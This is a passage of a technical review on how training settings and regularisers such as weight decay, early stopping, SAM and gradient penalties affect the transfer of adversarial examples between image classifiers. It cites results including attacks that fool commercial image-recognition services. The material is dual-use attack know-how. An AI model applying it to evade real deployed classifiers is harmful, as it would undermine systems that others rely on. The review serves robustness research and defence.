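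Flatness with respect to the weights matters for transfer only if it carries over to the input. The first layer provides a link, because it multiplies weights by inputs. Suppose that this layer is fully connected and computes $z = Wx$, and let $H_z$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to $z$. The Hessian with respect to the input is then $W^{\top}H_zW$, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to $W$ is that of $H_z$ multiplied by $\|x\|^2$. Provided that the largest eigenvalue of $H_z$ is not negative, it follows that

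$$\sigma(\nabla_x^2 L) \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\;\sigma(\nabla_W^2 L)$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any input. If the loss on an image is flat with respect to the weights, and the first-layer weights are modest, the loss must also be smooth around that image. The reverse does not follow, since this is only an upper limit and a sharp solution may still be smooth.

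Weight decay lowers the limit by shrinking $W$, at least in simple networks. In ResNets, batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so shrinking the weights before it barely changes what the network computes. Decay instead makes each update larger relative to the weights, much as a higher learning rate would.

Zimmer and Karame found on 100 CIFAR-10 images that networks trained at lower learning rates had larger input-Hessian eigenvalues, meaning they were less smooth.

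### Weight decay on the surrogate

Demontis and colleagues trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each classifier, choosing the settings so that both versions had similar accuracy. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 neurons and a weight decay of either 0.01 or 0. The task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The researchers trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times with different splits of the data.

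On average, attacks from the strongly regularised surrogates caused more errors. The difference was statistically significant for every type of surrogate, and it persisted when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. A second task, detecting malicious Android apps, gave the same result with a weight decay of 0.005. In that task, the attacker could add up to 30 of 5,000 features to an app but could not remove any, because removing features might break the app.

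They attribute the difference to the loss surfaces of weakly regularised surrogates, which vary more, so an attack soon gets stuck at a peak close to the original image. An attack on a strongly regularised surrogate has to move the image further before it succeeds, but the direction it finds is more likely to fool other networks.

Gubri and colleagues reached a different conclusion with larger networks. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates on CIFAR-10 at seven levels of weight decay, from 5×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻³, and attacked ten targets of various architectures, all trained with a decay of 5×10⁻⁴. They used the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) with a budget of 4/255. The ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates had their highest average success at 5×10⁻⁴, the same decay as the targets, while the ResNet-18 surrogates did better with lighter decay.

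The two studies are compatible if transfer success rises with weight decay up to a point and then falls. Demontis and colleagues compared only two levels of decay, so they could not have detected a peak between them. Their small networks, which had two classes and no decay in the weakly regularised version, may also have needed more regularisation than a ResNet does.

The peak at the targets' own decay may not be a matching effect, because 5×10⁻⁴ is also a standard choice for training accurate networks on CIFAR-10 and might have produced the best surrogates whatever decay the targets used. Gubri and colleagues never changed the targets' decay, so they could not check whether the peak would move with it. Their ResNet-18 result also counts against the simplest matching explanation, that using the same decay for surrogate and target helps. They suggest that lighter decay lets this smaller network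 mimic the complexity of the larger targets. If so, the functions that the networks learn need to match, and the same decay can produce different functions in networks of different sizes.

For poisoning attacks, where the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data, Demontis and colleagues did find that the best surrogates generally had about the same level of regularisation as the target. The gradients of these surrogates were also better aligned with the target's. They argue that alignment matters more than variability here because the loss surface for poisoning is already stable for most classifiers. But this evidence comes from surrogates such as support vector machines and logistic regression rather than neural networks, and some weakly matched linear surrogates still transferred better. It doesn't show that shared regularisation matters for adversarial images.

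### Stopping the surrogate early

Training a surrogate for less time can also improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the training images, and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. Attacks from the fully trained network succeeded 56.1% of the time across ten targets, compared with 70.2% when the same training procedure stopped at epoch 54. The gains were largest against the targets that were hardest to fool, such as VGG13 (from 27.8% to 45.5%), and smaller against an independently trained ResNet-50 (from 81.2% to 87.8%). On ImageNet, average success rose only from 17.8% to 20.0%.

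The stopping point was chosen using a separate set of networks, to avoid tuning the attack to the targets. The final targets were all fully trained, so stopping early made the surrogate's training less like theirs, but transfer still improved. This surrogate effect outweighed any reduction in transfer caused by the mismatch.

The timing of peak transfer depends on the learning rate. For each CIFAR-10 target, transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first learning rate cut. When the researchers made a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 instead, the peak moved with the cut, although the peak was smaller when the cut came at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate there was no peak. Sharpness dropped abruptly at each cut, then rose slowly as transfer declined.

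The drop in sharpness is compatible with the claim that low learning rates lead to sharp solutions, because a low rate can reduce sharpness for a few epochs before further training reaches a sharper solution. Gubri and colleagues describe training at a high learning rate as bouncing between the walls of a valley. Cutting the rate lets the weights descend to the flatter floor, but further training takes them into a narrower hole. Consistent with this account, training the surrogate with SAM, which lowers sharpness directly, improved transfer further.

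Earlier papers proposed that networks first learn robust features, which survive small perturbations, and only later learn brittle ones that transfer less well. Gubri and colleagues tested this by training surrogates on altered versions of CIFAR-10 in which either robust or brittle features predominate. Transfer from both kinds of surrogate peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. If the proposal were right, attacks from the brittle-feature surrogates should have kept improving as those surrogates learned more brittle features.

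### Changing the target instead

Zimmer and Karame asked what a defender could achieve by adjusting the same settings. Their main target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, with a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve. They changed one setting at a time from its default and averaged three runs.

The attack was much stronger than plain PGD. It used ten surrogates of various architectures at once and searched for perturbations in a region where the loss is high and flat. The budget was 8/255, and all ten surrogates used the default settings. The table gives some of the results for single networks.

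| Setting changed | Value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| | 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| | 4×10⁻⁶ | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| | 8×10⁻⁶ | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| | 4×10⁻⁵ | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| | 5×10⁻⁴ (default) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| | 4×10⁻³ | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| | 8×10⁻³ | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| | 1×10⁻² | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Learning rate | 1×10⁻⁴ | 0.83 | 0.48 |
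| | 2×10⁻⁴ | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| | 1×10⁻³ | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| | 2×10⁻³ | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| | 0.1 (default) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Momentum | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Batch size | 32 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| | 1,024 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| | 2,048 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

With the default settings, almost no predictions remained correct under the attack. Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁴ raised robust accuracy to 0.48 but reduced clean accuracy from 0.95 to 0.83. Reducing weight decay to 4×10⁻⁶ raised robust accuracy to 0.41 and reduced clean accuracy to 0.87. On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 10⁻³ helped much less, raising robust accuracy from 0.11 to 0.20 while clean accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.47.

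Robust accuracy does not change monotonically with weight decay in Zimmer and Karame's results, although they summarise the trend as better robustness with less decay. It peaks at a decay of 4×10⁻⁶, falls to 0.16 at 10⁻⁶, and also rises at the strongest end of the range.

The peak is probably mostly noise. A rough calculation, allowing for momentum and the falling learning rate, suggests that a decay of 4×10⁻⁶ acting alone would shrink the weights by about 12% over a full run of about 62,500 steps, and a decay of 10⁻⁶ would shrink them by about 3%. These training procedures are almost the same, so it is hard to see why one would make a network more than twice as robust as the other. Variation between runs is a simpler explanation, and it suggests that the 0.41 overstates the benefit of weak decay.

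The same calculation shows that learning rate and batch size change the effect of weight decay. At the default learning rate, the default decay is strong enough to shrink the starting weights to almost nothing. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the same decay would shrink them by less than 2%, so lowering the learning rate also removes almost all the effect of decay. Larger batches weaken decay too, because the optimiser takes fewer steps. A search over 100 combinations of settings supports this reading, and a low learning rate is evidently not necessary for robustness to transfer. The configuration that Zimmer and Karame selected for a single network had a learning rate of 0.129, slightly above the default, with weak decay (about 2×10⁻⁵) and batches of 1,024. Its robust accuracy was 0.51 and its clean accuracy was 0.87.

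### Smoothness, mismatch or underfitting

Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that weaker regularisation makes the target less smooth, so attacks computed on smooth surrogates no longer fit it. They support this with an upper bound on the probability of transfer, adapted from the same 2021 work by Yang and colleagues as the lower bound discussed earlier. The bound is the sum of one term for each network. The target's term is

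$$\frac{\xi_G}{\min L_G(x,y') - \epsilon B_G\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \overline{\sigma}_G\epsilon^2}$$

where $\xi_G$ is the target's average loss on clean images, the minimum runs over images and wrong labels $y'$, $B_G$ is the largest size of its input gradient, $\overline{S}$ is the highest gradient similarity on any image, and $\overline{\sigma}_G$ is its worst smoothness. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

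A less smooth target has a larger $\overline{\sigma}_G$, which makes the denominator smaller and raises the bound, although Zimmer and Karame state that the bound falls. Larger input gradients also raise it. Among the quantities in the denominator, only lower gradient similarity would offset these changes, so the formula supports an explanation based on similarity rather than on smoothness alone.

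Their measurements are consistent with this. They compared the gradients of a fixed surrogate, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, with those of targets trained at various rates. The median similarity was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached 0 at low ones. By the first-order formula, a fall in similarity from 0.25 to 0.05 cancels a fivefold increase in the size of the target's gradient.

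This also helps reconcile the results with the finding by Demontis and colleagues that strongly regularised targets were *harder* to fool. They tested target vulnerability with white-box attacks, where similarity is 1 by definition and the target with smaller gradients is safer. In a transfer attack, a weakly regularised target may have larger gradients, but in directions that the surrogate's attack does not follow. Zimmer and Karame likewise found that lower learning rates made targets more vulnerable to attacks that query them.

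However, similarity could be low only because the surrogate and target were trained differently. All ten surrogates used the default settings, so every change to the target's settings also created a mismatch, which could be mistaken for a defence. Mismatch would also explain why robust accuracy rises at both ends of the decay range. If mismatch is the cause, an attacker could recover most of the lost success by training surrogates with a low learning rate or weak decay.

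Underfitting is another possible explanation, since the more robust targets were also less accurate. Part of the effect may also come from the scoring, because Zimmer and Karame's formula counts a prediction as robust if the attack leaves it unchanged, even if it was wrong. At a decay of 10⁻², the target misclassified 21% of clean images, so its robust accuracy of 0.11 could come entirely from images it already got wrong. The same is true on ImageNet, where the target with the lowest learning rate misclassified 53% of clean images and had a robust accuracy of 0.20. Misclassified images cannot account for all of the 0.48 on CIFAR-10, because that target got only 17% of clean images wrong.

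Low accuracy alone does not explain the CIFAR-10 results either. Among targets with a clean accuracy of 0.84, robust accuracy was 0.49 with a low learning rate, 0.08 with strong weight decay and 0.04 with high momentum. Among those with a clean accuracy of 0.91, it was 0.27 with large batches, 0.15 with a low learning rate and 0.01 with strong weight decay. Weak regularisation, from a low learning rate or large batches, therefore protects targets in a way that a general loss of accuracy does not. These comparisons suggest that smoothness or gradient similarity explains the results better than underfitting does, although networks can underfit in different ways.

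To separate a target effect from mismatch, an experimenter could train surrogates and targets at both the default and a low learning rate, using several random seeds, and attack every combination. Let $T(a,b)$ be the success rate when the surrogate uses setting $a$ and the target uses setting $b$. The matching effect is then

$$T(\text{low},\text{low}) + T(\text{default},\text{default}) - T(\text{low},\text{default}) - T(\text{default},\text{low})$$

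The result would be zero if the learning rate affected only how good the surrogate is and how easily the target is fooled, and these two effects were additive. A large positive value would indicate an effect of matching the two networks' learning rates. Looking only at the case where both networks use the low rate could mislead, because attacks might fail there just because low-rate networks are poor surrogates. The same design works for weight decay and batch size.

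The budget should be smaller than 8/255, because at 8/255 the attack already succeeds almost every time against default targets, which leaves little room to see an increase. The score should include only images that every network classifies correctly. To check for underfitting, the experimenter could add targets trained at the default learning rate but stopped once they reach the accuracy of the low-rate targets. If these also resisted the attack, the low learning rate itself would not be responsible.

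Zimmer and Karame measured gradient similarity only against a surrogate trained at the default rate. Comparing the gradients of two low-rate networks trained with different random seeds would take less compute than running attacks. If the two networks' gradients are similar, mismatch is the likely cause. If they are as unrelated to each other as to the default surrogate's, low-rate training produces networks that are hard to attack from either kind of surrogate.

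### The choice of optimiser and dropout

Switching optimisers may matter less than changing an optimiser's settings. Zimmer and Karame cite an earlier paper they wrote with Andreina as evidence that the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule have little effect on robustness. BenShmuel saw stronger alignment early in training with Adam, but this difference may disappear by the end of training.

Recent work on Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each layer's update so that a few directions don't dominate it, addresses questions related to attack transfer. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) uses "robust" to mean accurate on corrupted data and "transferable" to mean useful for adapting a trained network to new tasks. A network could do well on both and still be easy to fool with adversarial examples made on a surrogate. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*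 (2026) compares Muon with SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, when networks train on adversarial examples. This comparison concerns how well each trained network resists attacks, not whether two networks trained with the same optimiser share weaknesses.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, can be used as a regulariser during training or as part of an attack. Gubri and colleagues describe a method, Ghost Networks, that applies dropout to an already trained surrogate so that the attack does not rely too heavily on one set of weights. Any gain comes from how the attacker computes the perturbation, so it provides little evidence about whether training two networks with dropout makes them more alike.

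## Penalties on gradients and sharpness

Weight decay and the learning rate affect a network's smoothness only indirectly, but a developer can also add a term to the training loss that directly penalises large gradients or sharp solutions. Zhang and colleagues compared four such methods and found that they usually made networks better surrogates, in some cases more than doubling transfer success. The targets in their main comparison were all trained in the standard way, so a penalty shared by surrogate and target cannot explain the gains.

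### The four training losses

The loss on one image is $L(\theta,x,y)$, and its average over all $n$ training images is $\bar{L}(\theta)$. The network's logits, $s_\theta(x)$, are the class scores that it converts into probabilities. In this section, $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty, not weight decay.

The input gradient penalty adds the length of the loss gradient with respect to each image:

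$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\|\Big]$$

The input Jacobian penalty uses the derivatives of all the logits, whichever label is correct:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x s_\theta(x_i)\|_F\Big]$$

The Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The weight gradient penalty works on the network's weights instead of its input:

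$$\bar{L}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta \bar{L}(\theta)\|^2$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\rho}\bar{L}(\theta')$$

Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM approximates it. At each step it computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss, and computes the gradient again. It then uses this second gradient to update the original weights. Each step therefore takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

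To a first approximation, SAM's loss is $\bar{L}(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla_\theta\bar{L}(\theta)\|$, so it closely resembles the weight gradient penalty. The main difference is that the weight gradient penalty squares the norm, so its effect weakens as the gradient shrinks, while SAM's does not.

### How the penalties reach the input

The input penalties shrink the surrogate's gradient, which does not in itself help an attacker, but they also reduce curvature. For example, a classifier with one input, $x$, and one weight, $w$, might give the correct label a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The slope of its loss then has size $w(1-p)$, and the curvature is $w^2p(1-p)$. With $w=4$ and $p=0.9$, the slope is 0.4 and the curvature is 1.44. Halving $w$ at the same $p$ halves the slope to 0.2 and cuts the curvature to a quarter, 0.36.

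Zhang and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They approximate the Hessian by the outer product of the input gradient with itself, whose largest eigenvalue is $\|\nabla_x L\|^2$. The approximation captures how curvature scales but is not a reliable upper bound. In the example with $w=4$, it gives a curvature of 0.16, a ninth of the true value.

A network can also reduce the input gradient penalty by becoming more confident, which flattens its loss at the training images. If $w$ doubles from 4 to 8 at the same image, $p$ rises to about 0.988 and the slope falls from 0.4 to about 0.1. But at the decision boundary, which an attack has to cross, $p=0.5$ and the curvature rises from 4 to 16. In this example, the Jacobian penalty avoids the problem because it acts on $w$ itself.

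Penalties on weights reach the input through the first layer, $z=Wx$, just as flatness does. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, the gradients with respect to $W$ and $x$ have sizes $\|g\|\|x\|$ and $\|W^{\top}g\|$, so

$$\|\nabla_x L\| \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W L\|$$

This link is loose because training can shrink the weight gradient while $\|W\|$ grows. The weight gradient penalty and SAM also use the gradient of an average loss. The gradients of different images partly cancel in that average, so individual images can keep large gradients.

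The measurements fit this account. All four methods generally made networks smoother, and stronger penalties had a larger effect. The input penalties improved smoothness much more than the weight penalties did, especially on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weight penalties do have an effect on the input, but that it is marginal and unstable.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, report an apparently much stronger link, a correlation of 0.93 across images between the sizes of the weight gradient and the input gradient. But both gradients contain the same factor, $g$, which is large for any image that is hard for the network. The correlation therefore shows that the same images have large gradients of both kinds, but not that training a network to have smaller weight gradients will also make its input gradients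 smaller.

### Transfer from penalised surrogates

Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of surrogate at five penalty strengths, keeping clean accuracy above 90%, and reported transfer rates for one strength per method. The table shows untargeted success rates against two of the targets, with error bars across three random seeds.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 8/255 | ImageNette, VGG16, 8/255 |
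|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3% ± 2.9 | 79.9% ± 3.4 | 28.7% ± 1.1 |
| Input gradient penalty | 62.3% ± 1.2 | 96.0% ± 0.4 | 62.5% ± 14.3 |
| Jacobian penalty | 74.2% ± 2.0 | 94.1% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 2.1 |
| Weight gradient penalty | 64.9% ± 3.3 | 94.2% ± 1.4 | 33.3% ± 9.9 |
| SAM | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 97.5% ± 0.5 | 58.7% ± 2.7 |
| SAM with input gradient penalty | 64.7% ± 0.3 | 97.6% ± 0.0 | 72.5% ± 10.9 |
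| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 83.1% ± 0.6 | 98.6% ± 0.2 | 76.6% ± 5.6 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every method is close to the maximum success rate, which hides large differences between them. At 4/255, SAM with the Jacobian penalty is almost 21 points ahead of the input gradient penalty alone. Against DenseNet-121 at 4/255, the input gradient penalty makes the surrogate worse than standard training does (63.7% compared with 70.7%). On ImageNette, the weight gradient penalty's small gain against VGG16 is well within its error bar.

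Higher accuracy cannot explain the gains, because on CIFAR-10 the input gradient penalty improved most attacks while lowering the surrogate's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.8%.

Regularising the ImageNette surrogates also improved attacks on commercial services, whose training is unknown. At 8/255, examples from the standard surrogate fooled Alibaba's service 18.6% of the time and Baidu's 30.0%. The input gradient penalty raised these rates to 48.8% and 45.8%, and adding SAM raised them to 55.8% and 54.2%. The rate for Amazon's service rose only from 9.4% to 11.0% with both methods.

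SAM also appeared to help vision transformers, which usually make poor surrogates for attacking convolutional networks. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, examples from a SAM-trained ViT-B/16 fooled six convolutional targets 11 to 32 percentage points more often than examples from the standard version. This comparison is less controlled than the others, because the standard transformer had extra pre-training data and strong augmentation, while the SAM version was trained from scratch without either.

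### Which training methods produce similar gradients

Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the gradient directions were between networks from every pair of training methods. They first did this within a single architecture, averaging the similarity over three pairs of networks with different random seeds for each combination of methods.

Whatever method a network was trained with, its gradient aligned better with that of a SAM network than with that of a standard network. This was true even of standard networks, which should have aligned better with each other if identical training made gradients similar.

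The input gradient penalty, the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples) aligned especially well with one another. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that all three directly penalise sensitivity to the input.

Measurements between architectures support both patterns. The next table gives the average gradient similarity between ResNet-18 surrogates and two VGG16 targets on CIFAR-10.

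| Surrogate training | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.131 |
| Adversarial training | 0.139 | 0.178 |
| Input gradient penalty | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 0.203 |
| Weight gradient penalty | 0.153 | 0.162 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 0.224 |

Compared with standard training, SAM raised similarity by 0.055 for the standard target and 0.058 for the adversarially trained one. This is a surrogate effect, because the increase is almost the same for both targets. The input gradient penalty changed similarity by −0.002 for the standard target and +0.043 for the adversarially trained one. This looks like a matching effect, because the change depends on how the target was trained. The Jacobian penalty shows some of both effects, with increases of 0.044 for the standard target and 0.072 for the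 adversarially trained one.

Two networks can therefore become more alike even when they are trained with different methods. If a developer uses adversarial training and an attacker penalises input gradients, their networks' gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.174, almost the same as the 0.178 reached when both use adversarial training. Both methods make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. These figures have no error bars, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

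Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation, which they stress is speculative, for SAM's broad alignment. Theoretical work links SAM to Bayesian learning, which uses many plausible sets of weights instead of one, so attacking a SAM network might resemble attacking an average of many networks. In the earlier example, each network's gradient had a cosine of 0.4 with a common direction. Averaging four such gradients keeps the common part and halves the size of the rest, which raises the cosine with the common direction to 0.66. The similarity to a new target then rises from 0.16 to 0.26, however the target was trained.

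### Why the smoothest surrogate is not always the best

Penalising the surrogate's input gradients raised transfer to the standard VGG16 target from 71.4% to 93.2% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but barely changed the similarity between the two models' gradients (0.139 with the penalty, 0.141 without). This is good evidence that a smoother surrogate improves transfer even when its gradients at the original image are no better aligned with the target's.

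SAM networks were less smooth than networks with an input penalty, but attacks made on them usually transferred better on CIFAR-10. Across all targets, budgets and goals, SAM beat the input gradient penalty in 23 of 24 comparisons and the Jacobian penalty in 18. Better alignment evidently made up for the lower smoothness. On ImageNette, however, SAM lost 21 of the 24 comparisons with the input gradient penalty and all 24 with the Jacobian penalty.

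The reversal is partly uncertain because the input gradient penalty's results on ImageNette varied greatly between seeds. Its lead over SAM against VGG16, 62.5% to 58.7%, is much smaller than its error bar of 14.3 points. The Jacobian penalty's lead over SAM is more certain, at 67.6% ± 3.6 to 42.3% ± 1.1 against MobileNetV2 at 8/255.

Image size might explain the reversal, although one result counts against this. ImageNette images are 224 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images are 32, so changing every colour value by 8/255 produces a perturbation seven times as long on ImageNette. The curvature correction grows with the square of that length, so smoothness could matter more there. However, transfer was less strongly correlated with smoothness on ImageNette than on CIFAR-10.

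The strength of SAM is another possible explanation. On ImageNette, Zhang and colleagues tried five values of $\rho$ from 0.2 to 3, and the SAM surrogate they reported used the smallest. On CIFAR-10 they used 0.1, the middle of the range tried for that dataset. The ImageNette networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made SAM less likely to reach a different kind of solution. The ranking of SAM and the input penalties may therefore depend on settings that the comparison did not hold constant.

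SAM combined with an input penalty gave the best result in most comparisons on both datasets. This is consistent with SAM mainly improving the gradient's direction and the input penalties mainly reducing curvature.

### Larger neighbourhoods for SAM

Gubri and colleagues provide independent evidence that SAM's strength matters. On CIFAR-10, attacks from a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled ten targets on average 56.1% of the time with ordinary training, about 77% with SAM at the usual $\rho$ of 0.05, and 85.5% with $\rho$ raised to 0.3. On ImageNet, the larger $\rho$ raised average success from 17.8% to 48.8%, a far bigger gain than early stopping gave.

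As with early stopping, they chose $\rho$ without using the final targets. For every variant of SAM they tested, the best $\rho$ for transfer was larger than the original value.

The larger $\rho$ can reduce accuracy. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 69.8% with ordinary training, 70.3% with SAM at the original $\rho$ and 67.9% with SAM at the larger one. Transfer still improved, so a better fit to clean images does not explain the gain. Regularisation in general does not explain it either, because raising weight decay above its usual value made the ResNet-50 a worse surrogate.

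SAM added much less when the attacker already combined many networks. LGV continues training a surrogate at a high learning rate, collects the weights along the way and attacks them together. At 4/255 on ImageNet, it succeeded 53.5% of the time when it started from an ordinary surrogate and 54.7% from a SAM surrogate. The averaging account of SAM would predict a small gain, although the gain could be small for other reasons.

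Zhang and colleagues found that LGV can undo the benefit of SAM and the Jacobian penalty. They trained a CIFAR-10 surrogate with both, then continued with ordinary training. Attack success against ResNet-50 at 4/255 fell from 81.2% with the original surrogate to 73.8% with the models LGV collected. The transfer advantage seems to depend on the weights staying in a particular region, and ordinary training at a high learning rate soon moves them out of it.

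### Regularising an existing surrogate

An attacker can also get these gains by fine-tuning a pretrained surrogate. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS* (Lipschitz regularised surrogate), fine-tuned pretrained surrogates for ten epochs with a penalty on the input gradient, its derivative, or both. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it.

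Their first-order penalty is the squared input gradient, $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|^2$, and their second-order penalty is the squared norm of the input Hessian, $\lambda\|\nabla_x^2 L\|^2$. Computing the Hessian for a large image would be too expensive, so they estimate both from nearby points. For the first-order penalty, the estimate is

$$\|\nabla_x L\|^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(\theta,x+hd,y)-L(\theta,x,y)}{h}\right)^2, \qquad d=\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

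This measures how much the loss rises after a small FGSM step of size $h$. The second-order version replaces the two losses with the two input gradients, so it measures how much the gradient changes along the step.

On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues used a DenseNet surrogate to attack five other networks at 4/255. Average success rose from 38.8% to 58.9% with the first-order penalty, 64.2% with the second-order penalty and 68.9% with both. On ImageNet, they used a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack ten networks at 8/255. Success rose from 27.7% to 64.5% with the first-order penalty, 67.6% with the second-order penalty and 69.9% with both.

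The second-order penalty did better, which fits the theory that curvature matters more to an attacker than gradient size, although the two penalties may not have been equally strong. With both penalties, the estimated Lipschitz constant fell from 977 to 50 for the ResNet-50 and from 5.5 to 0.6 for the DenseNet.

Chen and colleagues go further and adjust the surrogate during the attack itself. Their method, adversarial weight tuning, needs no training data beyond the image under attack. At each step it does the following:

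1. It updates the surrogate's weights to lower the loss on the clean image and on the current adversarial example, using SAM's two-gradient procedure.
2. It averages the updated surrogate's gradients at random points near the adversarial example.
3. It moves the adversarial example in the direction that raises the loss.

Tuning the surrogate's weights makes it harder to attack near the current example, so the perturbation has to still work after the weights have changed. The attack restores the original weights after finishing each image.

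They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and nine vision transformers as targets. Its average success rate was 61.7% with one surrogate and 69.5% with another. PGN, an attack that also samples nearby points but does not tune the weights, averaged 52.9% and 64.9%. Weight tuning therefore probably accounts for most of the difference of 5 to 9 points.

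The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Chen and colleagues argue that a small change to a network's weights has roughly the same effect as some small change to its input, so an adversarial example that survives input changes should also survive a change of network. They assume that the surrogate and target have the same architecture. Their experiment with transformers shows that the attack also works when the architectures differ, which their argument does not guarantee.

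### When the target is regularised

Gubri et al., Wu et al. and Chen et al. all regularise the surrogate and test how well attacks crafted on it transfer to other networks. Their gains come from regularising the surrogate, and do not establish whether a shared penalty makes two networks more vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples.

Applying an input penalty to the target could protect it or make it more vulnerable, because the penalty shrinks the target's gradient but may also raise its similarity to surrogates with a related penalty. The adversarially trained VGG16 illustrates the trade-off. Its similarity to the gradient-penalised surrogate was 0.174, compared with 0.139 for the standard target. By the first-order formula, its input gradient would need to be at least 20% smaller than the standard target's before the training offered any protection against that surrogate.

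Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this in their attacks on adversarially trained VGG16 targets. Against a target trained with a small adversarial budget of 0.01, attacks from the standard surrogate succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 77.0% from a surrogate with the same adversarial training and 91.2% from one with the input gradient penalty. A defender who tested only with the standard surrogate would have greatly overestimated the target's robustness, and an attacker could have exploited the target without copying its training.

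Copying the target's training mattered more when the target was trained with a budget of 0.05. Attacks from a surrogate trained the same way succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 47.1% for SAM with the Jacobian penalty and 22.5% for standard training. Matching may therefore become more important as the target's training differs more from standard training, but these experiments cover only adversarial training, and targets trained with SAM or a gradient penalty could behave differently.

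## Loss functions, softened labels and adversarial training

A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss. A developer can also replace cross-entropy with a different loss, soften the labels, or compute the loss on adversarial examples instead of clean ones. Label smoothing, the most common way of softening labels, makes a network a much worse surrogate but seems to leave it just as easy to attack. Adversarial training has surrogate, target and matching effects.

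### The training loss and the attack loss

Every transfer attack involves a training loss, which determines the surrogate's weights, and an attack loss, which determines the perturbation:

$$\theta_F = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L_{\text{train}}(\theta, x_i, y_i), \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_F, x+\delta, y)$$

The loss used to train a network and the loss used to craft an attack are often both cross-entropy, but they don't have to be. Only the training loss can make two networks more alike, since the attack loss changes neither of them. The attack loss can still change the transfer rate a great deal, so a fair comparison of training losses has to use the same attack loss throughout.

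The loss an attack maximises can greatly affect how well it transfers, as an experiment by Mądry and colleagues shows. They adversarially trained two copies of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then used one copy to attack the other at a budget of 8/255. One attack maximised cross-entropy. Another used a loss from Carlini and Wagner, based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. The Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly more effective against the network used to create it, leaving it with 46.8% accuracy compared with 50.0% under the cross-entropy attack. But it transferred much less well, leaving the other copy with 78.7% accuracy compared with 64.2% under cross-entropy.

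The number of steps also differed (30 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 7 for cross-entropy), so the loss may not explain the whole gap. It is still a likely cause, because the basic Carlini–Wagner loss stops changing once a wrong class scores higher than the correct one, which leaves the image only just across the surrogate's decision boundary.

### What the training loss changes inside a network

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine training losses on ImageNet, including ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, squared error, and a sigmoid loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. "Transferable" in their title refers to reusing a network's features for new tasks, and they did not test adversarial attacks. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each loss and used centred kernel alignment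 (CKA) to compare the internal activations of two networks per loss.

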